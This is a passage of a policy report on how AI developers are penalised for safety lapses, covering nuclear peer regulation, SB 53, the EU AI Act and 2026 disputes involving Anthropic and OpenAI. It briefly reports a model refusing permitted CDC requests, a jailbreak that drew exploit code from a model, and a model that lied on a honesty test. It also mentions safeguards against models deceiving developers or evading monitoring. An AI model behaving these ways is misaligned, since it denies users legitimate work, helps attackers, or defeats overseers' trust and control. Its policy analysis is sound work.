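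INPO had improved the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown. The decisive evidence came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had placed on shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management without success and then went to the NRC. Regular peer inspections had correctly identified weak supervision, but it took people who were there every night to reveal how bad things had become.

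Peach Bottom is evidence against starting with mild sanctions where an accident could be catastrophic. Fifteen months passed between INPO's lowest rating and the shutdown, and during that time the reactors depended on operators who could not be trusted to stay awake. King and Lenox expect closed meetings of chief executives to embarrass companies that lag behind. Private meetings with Philadelphia Electric's chief executive were likewise meant to shame him into action, but management mostly became defensive.

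Peer pressure had more effect once the plant was closed. In December 1987 the company refused to let INPO see its internal investigation. Pate insisted that INPO had a right to the facts, and within days an INPO manager was reading the interview notes. In his letter, Pate then blamed senior management for problems the company had described as confined to the plant. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable.

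Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January 1988 and resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA (2019), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. The letter probably contributed to his resignation, but two of the company's reactors had also been idle for ten months by then. The regulator went further later that year. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, proposed penalties for the individual operators as well as the company.

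INPO's influence over insurance also put pressure on the company. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insured the plant, required access to INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover, and the company had agreed to this in 1984. Federal rules required utilities to insure their sites against property damage, and a 1987 rule raised the required amount, as recorded in the NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (1988). A bad rating could therefore reach an insurer that the company needed. Pate's letter records no increase in premiums, so it is unclear how much this mattered at Peach Bottom.

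### When peer penalties are likely to work

King and Lenox give several reasons why nuclear operators found it easier than chemical makers did to regulate one another. There were fewer of them, and regulation limited competition between them. Most importantly, INPO could turn to the NRC, which King and Lenox, borrowing from the political scientist Joseph Rees, call a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By their count, INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, however, the shutdown came nine months before Pate asked the company to show the regulator his letter.

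Frontier AI developers are similar in number to the nuclear operators but, unlike them, compete for the same customers with similar products. A delay at one company can bring business to another, so competitors have a reason to exaggerate a breach, and the accused company has a reason to dismiss even a fair complaint. King and Lenox therefore want "informed outsiders" to inspect companies and impose penalties. The Frontier Model Forum's public rules do not provide for inspectors, so its members would have to rely on what the accused company chose to tell them.

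The companies do share an interest in one another's conduct, because one developer's disaster could bring strict laws for all of them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry. But a good reputation could not protect villagers who overused a forest from running out of wood, while a trade association can sometimes satisfy its members by improving public relations without reducing the danger.

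Exclusion is a stronger threat if other organisations act on it. The chemical distributors' code that Nash describes required members to stop doing business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with the code. Insurers, large customers or sellers of computing power might impose a comparable penalty on AI developers. Losing access to computing power would also slow an offender down, which losing membership alone would not do.

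The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could provide some of what the Forum lacks. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Alina Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says the body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

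Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine and expel firms, and US law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it, so an expelled firm loses much of its business. Stan reports that the AI companies first wanted federal oversight for their own body, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Without a law that requires membership, a developer could leave the new body as easily as chemical companies left theirs.

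### Antitrust limits on joint exclusion

Competitors who agree to exclude a rival may also break antitrust law. King and Lenox cite this risk as one reason the chemical association used so few explicit penalties. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A single company can usually stop dealing with another for its own reasons, but the legal risk grows when competitors jointly cut a rival off from something it needs.

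In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supplies retailer without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat this as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something retailers needed to compete. On that reasoning, expelling a company from a discussion group should be fairly safe legally for the other members. Jointly refusing to supply it with computing power would be much riskier, especially as Forum members Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the three largest sellers of cloud computing.

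Exclusion from an industry body is legally safest when the excluded company loses little, but then it is also a weak deterrent. If membership became essential, for example because insurers or governments required it, expulsion would deter companies more, but a court would also examine it more closely.

A safety motive would be a weaker antitrust defense than the companies might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, holding that the society could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A developer expelled for releasing a model too early could argue that its rivals were also restricting competition, particularly if they had a competing product ready. Agreements among developers to pause together raise the same problem.

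Fair procedure reduces the antitrust risk but doesn't remove it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wires to an outside broker without telling him why or letting him respond. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, partly because it had given him no hearing. An AI body would have a stronger defense if it published its rules in advance, told a company what it was accused of, and let someone other than the company's competitors decide.

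Government oversight would help with both problems. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, can review FINRA's penalties, which makes them harder to challenge as a private boycott and harder for competitors to abuse. The AI companies' current plan has no such supervisor, so their new body would have less power than FINRA to punish a member and would face more legal risk if it tried.

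## The US government's penalties against Anthropic in 2026

A government can shut out a developer without the agreement of the developer's competitors. It can stop buying the company's products, forbid government contractors to use them, and withdraw permission to supply certain customers. The US government did all three to Anthropic in the first half of 2026, during two disputes. It had not accused Anthropic of missing a safety commitment in either one. The Pentagon penalised the company for keeping a restriction, and the Commerce Department acted on a reported weakness in a model that federal agencies had tested before its release.

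### The restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov. Its terms of use were looser than the commercial ones, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon accepted these limits for some time. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

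In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

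Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

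Anthropic's two limits were promises about how it would release its models, so the Pentagon was in effect penalising a developer for refusing to weaken a commitment. Thayer (2026) defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. He accepts that such a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

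### From a cancelled contract to a blacklist

Losing the contract was a mild penalty. The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 0.02% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic that May. But Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

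The Pentagon designated Anthropic under both 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which applies to the military, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) states that the § 4713 determination was dated 3 March but did not reach the company until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

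Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to do so (Lin, 2026).

On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called a major victory for the company. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after it had taken two of the three measures in the case. It had since backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door once the military had deployed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still maintained that it could not trust a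 company that had criticised it in the press. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, that it should have given the company a chance to respond beforehand, and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under this law. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, reposted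 by Formosa Deportiva as *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with the California decision and were applying a different law, so the two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The surviving designation is also narrower than Hegseth's original ban. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

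The judges also focused on different kinds of restriction. The California court noted that the limits in Claude Gov's terms of use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The appeals court worried about restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. That concern has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although there is no evidence of malice and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. A customer can't easily inspect a model to find out what it will refuse in an emergency. This is a good reason for the military to choose another supplier, but a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

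### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, published in Business Standard, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

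The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the letter's arrival at 5:21 pm. A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. CNN reported the same deadline, but its source was also close to Anthropic, so there is no independent confirmation.

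The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, said this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thought the government was probably relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. That gave the order a more plausible legal basis than the supply chain designation had. But an executive order Trump signed on 2 June explicitly rejected mandatory licensing for new models, so Anthropic had little reason to expect a licence requirement ten days later.

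### The reported jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

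Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts broadly agreed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 54 security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. The signatories argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese models, could do the same things, and that the order took useful tools away from people defending computer systems. One of them, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said he had seen the research and found some valid findings but "no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this" (Gold, *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*).

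David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that a jailbreak giving people the use of a "cyber weapon" had to be serious. That would be fair if the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, but Anthropic says it did not, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings to help outsiders judge which account is right.

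Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and the company had acknowledged this when it released Fable. Commerce Department agencies had also tested the model and approved its launch, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. A jailbreak that friendly researchers find before it does harm is at most a near miss. If reporting one can lead to a product being taken off the market, developers have less reason to invite outside testing.

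### How access returned

A US official told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could end the dispute. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the filter stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for "certain trusted partners". In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to get this approval. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

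Anthropic also promised to give government testers wider access to new models and their safeguards before release, report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and work with other companies on a common standard. The order produced safety commitments within three weeks, whereas public criticism of xAI had gone on for six months before the company published its framework. Unlike criticism, the order took away the benefit of the release at once. Anthropic had an extra reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) lists this and Anthropic's federal contracts as likely incentives.

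It is less clear that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic had to fix a jailbreak that, according to the company's own tests, gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere. The wider testing may prove more valuable, but Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

### Comparison with a penalty ladder

Graduated sanctions normally come with a warning and a stated reason, match the seriousness of the breach, apply to everyone, and let the offender regain its standing.

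| | Supply chain designation | Export-control order |
|---|---|---|
| Prior warning | Three days | Reportedly 90 minutes |
| Stated reason | A four-page memo, after the first measures | National security, without details |
| Proportion | Banned contractors' non-military dealings too | Suspended two models worldwide over one jailbreak |
| Equal treatment | Same demand of all vendors, but only Anthropic blacklisted | No similar order against OpenAI |
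| Route back | Drop the two restrictions | Fix the jailbreak or obtain a licence |

Anthropic may have had more warning in June than the table suggests. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If officials made and explained those requests before 12 June, the order was an escalation rather than a first response. But Anthropic's statement describes only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, so any earlier explanation probably gave little detail.

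The obvious milder first step for the Pentagon was to end the contract. Instead, according to Yale Journal on Regulation, it passed over ordinary procurement channels and used a rarely used law. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had a legal duty to look for less intrusive measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the appeals court upheld the supply-risk designation, so the law at issue in that case may allow the government to start with a severe penalty.

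Equal treatment is harder to assess. Hegseth had told his department in January to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, so the demand applied to every AI contractor, though only Anthropic suffered for refusing. As for the export controls, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's models had shown comparable abilities but remained available. But later in June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. OpenAI therefore faced pressure too, but before its release and without a public order, which would have been a better way to treat Anthropic.

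The two disputes with Anthropic also became hard to separate. The administration said the June order was unrelated to the earlier dispute, but Hegseth responded to the order by writing that "every passing day" showed he had been right to remove the company from the Pentagon. A developer that suspects it was really punished for criticising the government has little reason to improve its safeguards, and other developers may learn to keep quiet about risks.

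The penalties differed most in what Anthropic could do to end them. It could satisfy the Commerce Department by improving a safeguard, much as an owner in Coevorden could avoid further penalties by branding his animals, but it could satisfy the Pentagon only by giving up a safety commitment.

### The case for acting without warning

The government's best argument for the June order is that the harm could occur while warnings and hearings were still under way. Anthropic itself says Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak gave criminals that ability, they could attack power grids or banks within hours. A public warning might also encourage attackers to look for the jailbreak. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix would take weeks, so officials who believed the danger was real had to choose between suspending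 the model and leaving it vulnerable in the meantime.

The possible losses are also very unequal. Suppose that suspending a model for three weeks costs $1 billion, while a successful attack would cost $1 trillion. The suspension is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Officials could then reasonably act on weak evidence and restore the model if they turned out to be wrong.

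But this reasoning depends on how much the suspension reduces the danger. If attackers can get the same help from several other models, suspending one makes little difference. The order was also poorly targeted, since it let Americans keep using a supposedly dangerous model while cutting off allied governments. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, called export control "very poorly suited" to the problem and said that allies should have been using the model for cyber defence.

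The government can also act quickly without secrecy or an open-ended ban. An emergency order could expire after, say, seven days unless the government gave the company its evidence and an independent reviewer agreed that the danger was real. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process, so the main disagreement in June was about procedure and evidence.

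The argument for speed is much weaker in the Pentagon dispute. The two sides had been negotiating since the autumn, and the government wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after the ban. The California court found no urgency that justified skipping a hearing. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation because it did not want to interfere with the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. That reasoning supports letting the Pentagon change supplier quickly, which Anthropic had offered to help with anyway.

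### The White House accord of September 2026

The administration then returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to prevent the models from hacking into systems. Third parties are to assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board is to review the company's internal reports on its controls.

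Outside assessment would improve on the White House pledges of 2023, which had no mechanism for monitoring compliance. It could show whether a company had the controls it promised. But the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who used the models for harm, which is different from penalising a developer that skips an audit.

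The government could have tied the accord to its existing powers. A company that refused an outside assessment could, for example, have received a private warning, then lost eligibility for new federal contracts, and finally needed approval for its next release. Congress would probably have had to authorise the last step, and Trump opposed new federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". Anthropic's voluntary pause on general releases from 30 November went further than the controls and audits Duball describes.

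## California's law and OpenAI's alleged breaches of its own framework

Under SB 53, California can sue a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework, whereas the White House accord relies on companies to police themselves. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the California law, in February over a coding model and in September over three later releases. OpenAI denies both accusations, and no court or regulator has publicly found a violation.

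### Duties under SB 53

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

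A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. The framework must cover danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, summed up the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then follow it and be honest about it.

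When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, including the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The developer may change its framework at any time, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

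Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. It applies to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported safety incidents and failure to follow the developer's own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to meet its reporting duties faces no fine under it. SB 53 doesn't set a method for counting violations, give the Attorney General power to block a release, or raise the maximum penalty for repeat offenders.

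California had considered much harsher penalties. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with a computing cost of $200 million, the caps would have been $20 million and then $60 million. This would have been a graduated sanction in Ostrom's sense, although even the cap for a first violation was high.

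Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have introduced outside audits in 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law has no audits.

The state therefore depends heavily on company staff to reveal breaches. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety employees who report a violation, and requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Attorney General Rob Bonta also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists",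 according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These measures should help the state detect breaches, but nobody knows how much.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

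OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It told Nolan (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify this in the model's safety report. The company's tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

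Several critics rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. The article presents The Midas Project's own case, but it also cites OpenAI's safety report. In the report's introduction, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with the High rating, but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

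OpenAI's position is questionable even on its own reading of the framework. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity, where it rated the model High without definitive evidence that it reached that threshold, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. If OpenAI had treated autonomy with the same caution, the model would have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading of the framework.

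A developer has a commercial reason to conclude that a model falls below a threshold. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. There is no direct evidence that such pressure led OpenAI to make them either, but its own experts were judging whether its product needed costlier safeguards.

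SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's belief that the framework's wording was ambiguous could therefore help it defend what it wrote in the safety report, but to defend the release it would probably have to persuade a court that its interpretation was correct.

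The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use. A prompt ruling on the February complaint could have settled what the framework required before the question came up again.

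### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. The framework describes three tiers of increasing risk for each danger except manipulation. At the highest tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control.

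The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, but its response did not explain why the tiers were missing. It pointed to the safety findings in its system cards (its name for model cards) and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. It also said the newer framework explains how OpenAI's practices align with specific regulatory requirements.

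For cyberattacks, the omission may be mainly a matter of labels. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This closely matches the new framework's description of its highest cyber tier, so a reader could work out the likely tier.

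The more serious gap is loss of control, for which the Preparedness Framework has no assessment, according to The Midas Project. OpenAI may have covered part of this risk, because it uses the framework to assess AI self-improvement, which it names as one possible source of loss of control. But the new tiers also depend on whether a model can deceive people and escape monitoring.

OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the wording of its new framework. It promises there to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It also doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. However, OpenAI says in the framework that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk, and SB 53 requires it to summarise its assessments under the framework and their results. If OpenAI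 decided that a tier for loss of control was impracticable, it could have published that decision and its reasons.

The alleged breach is more serious if OpenAI released Astra without assessing loss of control than if it did the assessment but left out the result. Outsiders can't tell which happened, although the Office of Emergency Services may have received confidential information about internal use.

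The Attorney General can demand the records. In October he served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement mentions neither SB 53 nor the missing tiers. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

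### Vague promises are safer for the company

The new framework may also have reduced what California can enforce. The February complaint treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. Since May, OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal document and kept the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In the new document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't specify which safeguards apply to each tier.

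A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore be harder to bring under SB 53 today. The Attorney General could still argue that both documents count, because OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices. Anthropic also keeps its legal framework separate from its more detailed voluntary policy.

Safety frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it examined below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable. A court can't easily decide that a company accepted too much risk if the company never stated its limit.

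A precise promise would be much easier to enforce, as an example from xAI shows. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if it had been, a prosecutor could have cited the 50% limit. A company that wants to avoid such a case can leave numerical limits out of its next framework.

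Developers also set their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new report. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that the published evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied and that it had done further safety tests before launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

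One reasonable argument for leaving the content to companies, made by the policy analyst Dean Ball, is that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher largely accepts this, but objects to companies writing the rules that others will judge them by. She points to American accounting standards, which a nonprofit board of experts writes under a federal regulator's supervision. A similar body for AI could make breaches easier to prove without asking legislators to choose technical thresholds.

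### How small the Californian fine is

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, about every 26 minutes. That fine is also about 0.00014% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites.

The total could be larger if a court counted several violations. For the September allegations, it might count each of the three releases as one violation, for a maximum of $3 million. If it instead counted each missing tier separately, three releases with three missing tiers each would make nine violations, for a maximum of $9 million, or a little under four hours of revenue.

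Such a fine could still deter a company from withholding an assessment it has already made. Publishing the assessment might take a few days of staff time, so even a $100,000 fine could exceed what the company would save by withholding it. The exception is an assessment with results so alarming that publishing them would put off customers or bring in regulators.

However, the maximum fine for one violation might not deter OpenAI from skipping an assessment to release a model sooner, even if the company were certain to be caught. Revenue of $20 billion a year is about $385 million a week. If an earlier release raised one week's revenue by 1%, OpenAI would gain about $3.8 million before costs, nearly four times the fine.

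### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a wider range of measures against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can begin with an informal dialogue or a formal request for documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand technical access. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market.

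The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of $20 billion, OpenAI could face a fine of up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
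| SB 53, nine violations | $9 million | 3.9 hours |
| SB 53 before the amendment, one violation | $10 million | 4.4 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 11 days |

These enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. There is no publicly known case of the Commission using them to fine a frontier developer or restrict its access to the market. Earlier steps are harder to track because the Commission doesn't have to publish its requests for information. A fine within a few months would have been unusually fast, because the Commission must first share its preliminary findings and let the company respond.

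The European system looks more like a penalty ladder than California's does, but the Commission doesn't have to take the steps in order. It can fine a company for refusing to supply information, for example, without evaluating the model first. The size of a fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the law sets no automatic increase for a second offence. The Commission can also use information requests and evaluations to find out what happened, so a company that has done nothing wrong may face them too.

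SB 53 is graduated only in that a court can impose less than $1 million for a minor violation. The maximum is the same for a developer's tenth violation as for its first, and the law contains no harsher sanction for repeated violations. The Attorney General can try other laws, as he did in November, but a company can't predict from SB 53 what sanctions it will eventually face for repeated breaches.

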